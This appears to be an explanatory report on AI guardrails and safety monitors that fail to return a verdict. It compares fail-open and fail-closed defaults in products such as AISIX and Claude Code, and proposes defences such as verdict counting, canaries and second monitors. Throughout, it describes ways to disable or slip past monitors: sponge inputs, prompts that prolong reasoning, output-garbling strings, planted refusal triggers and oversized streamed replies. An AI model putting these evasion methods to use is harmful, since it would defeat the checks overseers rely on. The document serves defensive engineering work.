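MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, offers a gateway that sends text to Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. According to MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy*, the gateway waits five seconds for a verdict by default and rejects the request with status code 503 if none arrives. Text that breaks the rules gets 403 instead, so a client can tell an outage from a verdict. MuleSoft chose this behavior, and other products that use Bedrock Guardrails could handle a missing verdict differently.

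Operators can set MuleSoft's gateway to fail open, which lets requests through when no verdict arrives. The documentation's example, headed "High Availability", also shortens the wait from five seconds to three. Together, these settings make the gateway more responsive but easier to get past. If a check normally takes 0.3 seconds, an attacker would have to slow it about 17-fold to reach the five-second limit, but only tenfold to reach three seconds. The documentation doesn't describe a header that marks requests let through unchecked.

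The gateway also never checks streamed replies, even when the operator has chosen the strict setting.

| Product | Default when the check fails | Main sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | The reply goes out unfiltered | An error object in a successful response |
| Google's platform with Model Armor | The request continues unscreened | A log entry, if logging is on |
| LiteLLM with Model Armor | The request fails | A failed request |
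| MuleSoft with Bedrock Guardrails | The gateway rejects the request | Status code 503 |
| AISIX | The gateway blocks the request or reply | Status code 422 and a named cause |
| Claude Code auto mode | The action doesn't run | A message to the agent |

### A gateway that reversed its default

AISIX, another gateway, used to let requests through when a guardrail's external service failed. Since version 0.11.0, it has blocked them by default, according to *Guardrail Behavior* in its documentation. The documentation recommends letting requests through only where availability matters more than enforcement.

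The change affects operators of the open-source version who never set the option and may not have known that their guardrails failed open. After the upgrade, a guardrail outage that would once have gone unnoticed will stop their traffic.

Another change, by contrast, widened the fail-open setting to cover text that the gateway can't read, such as a malformed request. The built-in filters for keywords and personal data used to ignore this setting because they don't depend on an outside service. If an operator had already turned it on for these filters, they will let unreadable requests through after the upgrade. The documentation advises checking for this before upgrading.

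When an AISIX guardrail fails open, the gateway records the cause, such as a timeout at a particular service. It also counts these bypasses and labels outages separately from rule violations, so an operator can set an alert for them. Of the products covered here, AISIX has the most detailed documented record of missing verdicts.

An empty record doesn't prove that a guardrail checked everything. AISIX doesn't screen uploaded files, and the usage record for an upload doesn't show this. A guardrail that an operator has created but not attached to a model, team or key checks nothing, and the gateway logs one warning about it.

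Long replies can also get past the AISIX guardrail. To check a streamed reply, AISIX holds it in a buffer of 262,144 bytes by default, or about 65,000 tokens of ordinary English. It normally blocks a reply that outgrows the buffer. If the operator has chosen to release such replies, AISIX sends them without a complete check and doesn't record a bypass. Anyone who could make the model write at that length, for example with the prompts that keep a model generating, could exploit this setting.

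### Faults in which the default mattered

None of this documentation describes an outage in which an unfiltered reply or action caused harm. That is weak evidence that no such harm has occurred, because users have little reason to complain when a filter fails open. The best-documented faults come from Claude Code, where work stops when a verdict is missing.

Until version 2.1.216 of Claude Code, every request to the auto mode classifier failed if a user's login token expired or another session replaced it. Auto mode then denied every action that needed a check until someone refreshed the token. Claude Code now refreshes the token itself and retries.

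A similar fault affects some customers who use Claude through Amazon. If their account doesn't have permission to run the classifier's model, every check fails until an administrator grants it. Gateways can also cause missing verdicts by cutting responses short or rewriting them.

None of these faults involved an attacker, and each could last a whole session or longer. If auto mode had allowed actions by default, the agent would have run all its commands unchecked during that time, and everything would have seemed to work. Because it blocked actions instead, users had a reason to report the problem, as Saltzer and Schroeder predicted in their argument for fail-safe defaults.

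Even when other actions are blocked, the agent can still read files and make most edits inside the project, because these don't need the classifier. Before version 2.1.280, Claude Code immediately denied each action when Anthropic's server returned no verdict, and the agent could keep trying indefinitely. Claude Code now waits before some retries and stops after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

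Users tired of waiting can still leave auto mode. Anthropic suggests approving the actions by hand, but they can also start a session with almost all checks off. In June 2026, before auto mode became the default, 25% of interactive sessions began that way.

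## What the cases share, and how to build a monitor whose failure shows

An expired login token and a hostile web page can both leave a coding agent with an action waiting and no verdict from the monitor. The harm then depends largely on what the surrounding software does. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | What the monitor lost | Did an error appear? | What can turn the fault into harm |
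|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge examples | Time or energy | A timeout, if there is a limit | Passing items that exceed the limit |
| Prompts that prolong reasoning | Time, and often the final answer | A timeout or cut-off | Passing items whose check didn't finish |
| Strings that garble the output | Readable output | Only with a strict parser | Passing anything not marked as harmful |
| Distracting text and long transcripts | Judgement | No | Trusting every well-formed verdict |
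| Weapons text in malware | A readable verdict | Often not, since a refusal can arrive as a success | Recording a refusal as "nothing found" |
| Strings that provoke false alarms | Usefulness | No | Blocking every flagged item, or switching the monitor off |
| The shopping agent's slow guardrail | Time | A timeout | Allowing unchecked actions, or blocking so many that work stops |
| Outages of commercial filters | The whole check | An error field, a log entry or a failed request | A vendor's default that passes unchecked text |

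Most of these faults leave some trace, and software can respond to it without knowing the cause. A rule that holds every item that lacks a clear "allow" works against sponge examples, planted weapons text, network faults and attacks of this type that nobody has invented yet. But it does nothing about the well-formed but worthless verdicts that distracting text or an optimised string can cause. Those may show up only indirectly, for example as a jump in the share of blocked items.

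The same trick can cause either kind of failure, depending on the monitor. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists several ways that text in a document can disrupt a model reading it in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The text can make the model begin each sentence with the marker that ends its output, which leaves the reply empty. It can also make the model swap letters for lookalike characters. A parser that flags an item only if it finds the word "unsafe" would then pass the item. The text can also tell the model that it may not use one of its tools. A malware scanner that stopped using its unpacking tool might still return "clean" for a compressed file whose contents it never saw.

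When a monitor must answer in a fixed format, an input that would have stopped it from giving a verdict can instead produce a meaningless one. This failure can go unnoticed unless the software also records how much probability the model gave to the permitted answers. Companies that rent a monitor may not have access to that number. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, a guide from the nonprofit security organisation OWASP, advises against revealing detailed token probabilities. Withholding them makes a model harder to copy, but it also removes a sign that a monitor has stopped working.

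### Recording and counting verdicts

A monitor's code should return "allow", "block" or "no verdict". A "no verdict" result should include its cause, such as a timeout, a refusal or a file that the model read only in part. Later code can then respond to the cause without inferring it from an empty reply.

Many programs substitute a default for an invalid model reply instead of rejecting it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model and act on its reply, and found 146 instances of this across 30 systems. For each place, language models worked out what the program ought to check, using only a description of its task, and separately listed what the code did check. Human reviewers verified each step.

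In one instance, an optional policy check in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the code returns "allow". Two later safeguards would block the action if the check reported an error, but they never act because the code has already turned the error into an ordinary "allow". STORM, a system that writes research articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects it only if the reply starts with "No", so it approves the topic if the model refuses to answer or replies with a lowercase "no".

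A mishandled refusal can do damage of its own. Codewhale, a coding agent, runs a model's reply as Python if the reply contains a certain marker. In one test, a model refused a request but mentioned the marker in its explanation, and Codewhale ran two fragments of the explanation as code.

Weng and colleagues call the use of defaults "fail-open handling", but their label also covers some cautious defaults, such as the one in JARVIS, where no tool runs unless the reply contains a "yes". The pattern was also rarely decisive in an attack. Only 23 of the 146 instances were technically exploitable, and rejecting the invalid reply would have hindered the attack in only one, and only partly. However, the researchers excluded faults that need a non-default configuration, which includes any setup where an operator has turned on an optional safety check.

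They also triggered 38 faults of all kinds and repaired them in code. Every repair stopped the original attack, and 35 also stopped a variant of it. This is encouraging for simple code checks in general, but it barely tests failing closed, because almost none of the repairs dealt with a missing verdict.

The next step is to compare the number of verdicts with the number of items. The item count has to come from the component that carries out the actions, because a monitor's log omits anything that never reached it. Suppose an agent system proposes 100,000 actions in a day, and the monitor's log contains 99,000 allows, 450 blocks and 500 missing verdicts. These total 99,950, so 50 actions bypassed the monitor. Matching by an identifier for each action is safer than comparing totals, because a retry that produces two verdicts for one action could hide the fact that another action has none.

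*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage by AI agents, describes several such safeguards in its own test software. If a database check runs for more than 30 seconds, the software records a failure, "never a silent pass". The researchers also found that a typo in a configuration file could make the software skip a check and turn a failed run into a pass. None of the 76 checks had this error, but the researchers added code to detect it. Recording missing verdicts wouldn't have caught the error, because the skipped check would never have started. Detecting a skipped check requires a list of the checks that should run.

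A complete count still doesn't prove that the verdicts have any effect. In Weng and colleagues' tests of Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, the policy engine denied a forbidden click every time, but the code that performed the clicks never read the decision. The operator should therefore also compare the list of actions the policy engine denied with the list of actions that ran, and treat any action on both lists as a fault.

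### Limits on each item and each source

Zhou and colleagues argue that a guardrail should block harmful actions, allow harmless ones, and return a verdict within a predictable budget of time and computation. Keeping to that budget requires limits on input tokens, output tokens and seconds, which software outside the model has to enforce. OWASP recommends timeouts and caps on input size and the number of queued actions, but leaves the values to the developer.

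Operators can choose the values by measuring harmless traffic. If the time limit lets the monitor finish checking 99.5% of harmless actions, the other 0.5% will lack a verdict even when nobody is attacking. A limit long enough for 99.9% reduces that share to 0.1%, but lets each hostile action occupy the monitor for longer. If the two limits are 4 and 12 seconds, 1,000 hostile actions can use up to 1.1 hours of processing under the lower limit and 3.3 hours under the higher one.

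When an item reaches its limit, the software should stop the model and record that the verdict is missing. If the software forced an immediate answer instead, the log would show an ordinary verdict based on unfinished reasoning, so a forced "allow" shouldn't count as approval.

Limits on each item don't prevent one source from sending many slow items. In Zhou and colleagues' test with a shared guardrail, one affected agent kept the others waiting for about two minutes. A separate queue for each agent would prevent most of this delay. Suppose a guardrail can run 20 checks at once for ten agents, and each agent may run two at a time. An agent stuck on a hostile page then takes up at most a tenth of the capacity. But a busy agent can't use capacity that the others leave idle, so its checks take longer even when there is no attack.

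It isn't always clear what counts as a source. Per-user limits did little in Miao and colleagues' simulation, where the attacker had 20 accounts. When an agent reads a hostile website, a per-user limit would penalise the user, who is the victim. Giving each agent session its own queue contains the damage better, and the system can also track which websites supplied the text whenever a check runs slowly. Any limit should count tokens or seconds as well as requests, because one hostile request can take as much work as dozens of normal ones.

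### Where an item without a verdict goes

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the harmful items it judges, and attackers have found a way to disable it on half of all harmful items. If the system fails open, the share of harmful items it stops is

0.5 × 0.90 = 45%.

If it fails closed, the share is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 95%.

The catch rate among returned verdicts is 90% in both cases, so an operator who relied on it alone could not distinguish a system that lets through 55% of harmful items from one that lets through 5%. Failing closed also makes the attack counterproductive, because 10% would have got through without the attack.

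Holding actions that lack a verdict delays harmless work. If 0.5% of 100,000 harmless actions a day lack a verdict, the system holds 500 of them. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes 25 hours, which is more than three people can do in a working day. Most reviews will end in approval. If there are ten harmful actions a day and five disable the monitor, about one held action in 100 is harmful. A missing verdict is still useful evidence, because that proportion is 100 times the proportion among all actions.

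The 95% figure assumes that nobody releases a harmful item after the system holds it. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers did no better with held items, the system would stop 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.136 = 51.8% of harmful items, only slightly more than the 45% it would stop if it failed open.

A cheaper automated check can decide some of these cases before a person sees them. As a rough guide, Uber's fast guardrail let through 15% of generic attacks and at least 99% of harmless requests. The table compares the options under the same assumptions.

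| What happens without a verdict | Harmful items stopped | Effect on 500 harmless items |
|---|---|---|
| The system allows the item | 45% | None |
| A person decides, and rejects 13.6% of harmful items | 51.8% | 25 hours of review |
| A fallback check decides, and misses 15% of harmful items | 87.5% | At most about 5 wrongly blocked |
| A person decides, and rejects 90% of harmful items | 90% | 25 hours of review |
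| The system blocks the item for good | 95% | All 500 blocked |

The fallback check does nearly as well as a very careful reviewer and takes almost none of the reviewer's time, but only if the input that disabled the monitor doesn't also disable the fallback. A fixed list of permitted commands avoids this risk because it doesn't depend on a language model.

A person will still need to review some items, and attackers can exploit that. ESET warns that attackers might steer AI agents towards actions that require human review to gain time. A held payment can wait safely, but a warning about a break-in already under way shouldn't sit behind 500 routine cases. The review queue therefore needs priorities, and the reviewer should see why the verdict is missing.

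The choice between these options should depend on how easily someone can undo the action. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises that agents should stop and escalate to human reviewers in uncertain situations. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the guidance as calling for human approval "where the cost of error is high", for example when an agent resets a system, sends data out of the network or deletes critical records.

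Blocking some actions is more dangerous than allowing them. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a gate that checks commands from a language model before a robot carries them out. For ordinary commands, the gate fails closed, rejecting the command if the mission has expired, a field is missing or the checker hits an error. Because the gate may be unavailable in an emergency, a separate policy can authorise a few safe actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip or calling for help. The gate also has to be a mandatory part of the path to the motors, or the robot might carry out the model's raw command after the gate crashes.

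These ideas give a set of defaults that an operator could adapt.

| Type of action | Default without a verdict |
|---|---|
| Searching, or reading public pages | Let it run and review it later |
| Editing a file that has a saved earlier version | Let the fallback check decide |
| Paying, deleting, or sending data out | Hold it for a person |
| Stopping a machine in an emergency | Always let it run |

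The system should choose the row from the tool and its exact inputs. If it used the agent's description of the action, hostile text could cause the agent to describe a deletion as tidying up. The categories also have gaps. A search can leak a secret if the agent puts one in the query, and a harmless-looking step can prepare a harmful one. Reading a password file changes nothing until something sends the password elsewhere, so the check on outgoing data has to work even if the system let the earlier step through.

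### Canaries and what they miss

The most direct way to look for worthless verdicts is to send canaries (test items with known right answers) through the monitor along with real traffic. If the monitor fails on a random 5% of items, the chance that at least one of 59 canaries reveals it is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^59 = 95%.

Detecting a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence takes 299 canaries. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is three divided by the failure rate. Even 299 canaries add little work when there are 100,000 real items a day.

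The timing of canaries matters as well as their number. With one canary every 15 minutes, an operator would discover a complete failure within 15 minutes. At 100,000 actions a day, about 1,000 would pass in that time. A ten-minute fault might fall between two canaries and go unnoticed.

Canaries should include harmless items, to expose a monitor that blocks everything. They also have to be easy enough that a working monitor reliably gets them right. A monitor that normally misses 10% of harmful items will fail some hard canaries even when it is working normally. The operator could use hard canaries and compare the failure rate with its usual level, but that takes many more canaries.

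In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) confirmed 18 faults in 11 projects that provide safety checks for language models and agents. For each fault, Liao ran the same test item, called a canary, through the software before and after a public repair. In NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding safety checks, a detector correctly matched a forbidden pattern, but nothing connected this result to the decision to block, so the text went out. After the repair, the system blocked the same canary. In Invariant, the analyser found a forbidden tool call inside a larger message, but a later step discarded the finding because only the outer message was labelled as awaiting a decision.

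A canary test therefore needs to check both whether the monitor detected the item and whether the system acted on the result. Testing the detector alone would not have revealed the fault in NeMo. The canary must also be harmless if the system fails to stop it. Liao used items such as fake credentials and the names of forbidden tools.

The 18 faults don't show how common the problem is, because Liao chose cases that were easy to reproduce and left out those where the software crashed or failed closed. None of the faults required an attacker. They appeared where developers added message formats, streaming or image inputs, or changed how components exchanged results. Running canaries after every such change would catch many of these faults before release, as long as the test item appears only in the new part of the message. If it also appears in the old part, the monitor may catch it there and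 pass the test despite the gap.

Canaries can't detect a failure that only the attacker's own item causes. A malware file with planted weapons text makes the scanner refuse only that file, so the scanner still classifies all 59 canaries correctly. Operators can build canaries that contain attacks such as padding, refusal triggers or a long harmless history, but these only cover methods the operators already know.

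Another approach is to test the monitor on the incoming text itself. The software copies the text, adds an obviously forbidden command and runs the monitor again on the copy. If the monitor doesn't block the copy, something in the text has probably disabled it. This doubles the number of calls, so it might suit only long files or risky actions. It would also miss partial failures, in which the monitor could still catch an obvious command but not a disguised one. To detect text that causes false alarms, the software would also have to attach the text to something plainly harmless and check whether the monitor blocks it.

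### Monitors with different weaknesses

A second monitor helps to the extent that the first one's failures don't affect it. The chance that an input disables both is

P(first fails) × P(second fails | first fails).

If two monitors each fail on half of harmful items and their failures are independent, both fail on 25% of the items. If they share the same weakness, both fail on the same 50%, and the second catches nothing that the first misses.

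Whether a second model helps can depend on which one is chosen. In Cohen's malware test, a second Claude model would not have helped after the first refused, but ChatGPT or DeepSeek would have found the malware. Zhou and colleagues' hostile text worked more widely, prolonging the reasoning of seven models besides the one they had developed it on. By contrast, strings that caused false alarms in Llama Guard 3 had almost no effect on GPT-4o, and altered photos rarely triggered a second guardrail. Meaningless strings and tiny image changes seem to depend on the details of one model, whereas readable text exploits habits that many models share.

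NIST also warns that a detection system may fail in the same situations as the model it monitors. If an agent and its monitor use the same model, a document that misleads the agent into deleting files may also convince the monitor that the deletion is fine. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance suggests requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from a human as well when the stakes are high. Several agents would provide less protection if they were all built on one model, because the same document might mislead all of them.

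An operator can measure the overlap by collecting the items that disabled the first monitor and running the second on them. The second monitor's average accuracy isn't a good substitute, because it says nothing about these particular items. If the second monitor fails on 10% of them and catches 90% of the rest, a system that fails open only when both are silent stops

0.45 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 85.5%

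of harmful items, up from 45% with the first monitor alone.

Running the second monitor only when the first returns no verdict keeps the cost low but doesn't catch worthless verdicts from the first. Running both on everything would expose disagreements but double the cost. A compromise is to run the second on a random sample of ordinary traffic. For upgrades, *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a blog post on operating such systems, similarly recommends running the old and new versions side by side on live traffic and examining their disagreements before switching over.

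The rule for combining verdicts also determines which attacks become easier. If both monitors must approve an action, an attacker has to defeat both to get a harmful action through, but can stop harmless work by disabling either. If one approval is enough, the reverse is true. A system could require both approvals for payments and deletions, but only one for searches.

### Coverage of reviews after the fact

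When a monitor reviews records after the fact, its operator can at least report how much it reviewed:

coverage = items with a usable verdict / items it should have reviewed.

A report of "no problems found" means much less at 60% coverage than at 99%.

OpenAI has published a figure of this kind for its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief Australia, less than 0.1% of the agents' traffic is outside the company's monitoring, mostly in custom or local setups, and OpenAI is working to close the gap. This is a useful disclosure, but it concerns traffic that the monitor never receives. Some of the traffic that it does receive may still produce no verdict. If a company has a million sessions, with 0.1% outside the monitor's reach and 2% of the rest ending in errors, the number with a usable verdict is

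1,000,000 × 0.999 × 0.98 = 979,020,

or 97.9%. A report should give both figures.

An average can also hide a group that nobody reviews. Suppose 1% of sessions are too long for the monitor to finish. Overall coverage is 99%, but coverage of these long sessions is zero. Monitors most often overlook dangerous actions in long sessions. Custom setups raise a similar concern, because their users may be doing unusual work. Operators should break coverage down by length, agent and type of setup, and have people read a random sample of the records the monitor did not read.

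Coverage also needs to be measured against a deadline, because a monitor with a backlog as long as the Bro intrusion detector's could reach full coverage long after an intruder had left. Reporting the share of records reviewed within an hour and within a day would show the delay.

### Official guidance

OWASP's guide recommends limits on size and time, quotas for each source, monitoring for unusual resource use, and "graceful degradation", which means keeping part of a service running under heavy load. It doesn't cover what to do when a safety check returns no verdict, so a developer who followed it could cap a monitor's running time and still let every timed-out item through.

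Graceful degradation can make a system less safe if its developer treats the monitor as optional. For example, a chatbot that keeps answering users while its filter is down has, in one sense, degraded gracefully. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends both graceful degradation and fail-safe defaults. An agent can do both by switching to a mode with fewer permissions, such as read-only, when its monitor fails. The guidance also recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and a missing verdict from the monitor could trigger the same rules.

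Their guidance names sponge attacks as a risk and recommends overlapping controls and keeping high-risk agents separate from the rest. It also advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would limit the harm if a monitor failed. But it doesn't define an "uncertain scenario". A person would probably count a timed-out safety check as one, but a program like Gemini CLI's policy check has already recorded the timeout as approval.

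More detailed standards may take a while. NIST (2026) held workshops and reviewed 87 papers on monitoring AI systems after their release, and found a lack of trusted guidelines and standards. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor detected an anomaly. NIST separates checking that a system still works as intended from checking that its infrastructure provides a consistent service. Worthless verdicts are mainly a problem for the first check, and timeouts for the second. The infrastructure check received relatively little attention in both the workshops and the literature. A team that assigns the two checks to different departments could miss a monitor that answers every request on time but gets the answers wrong.
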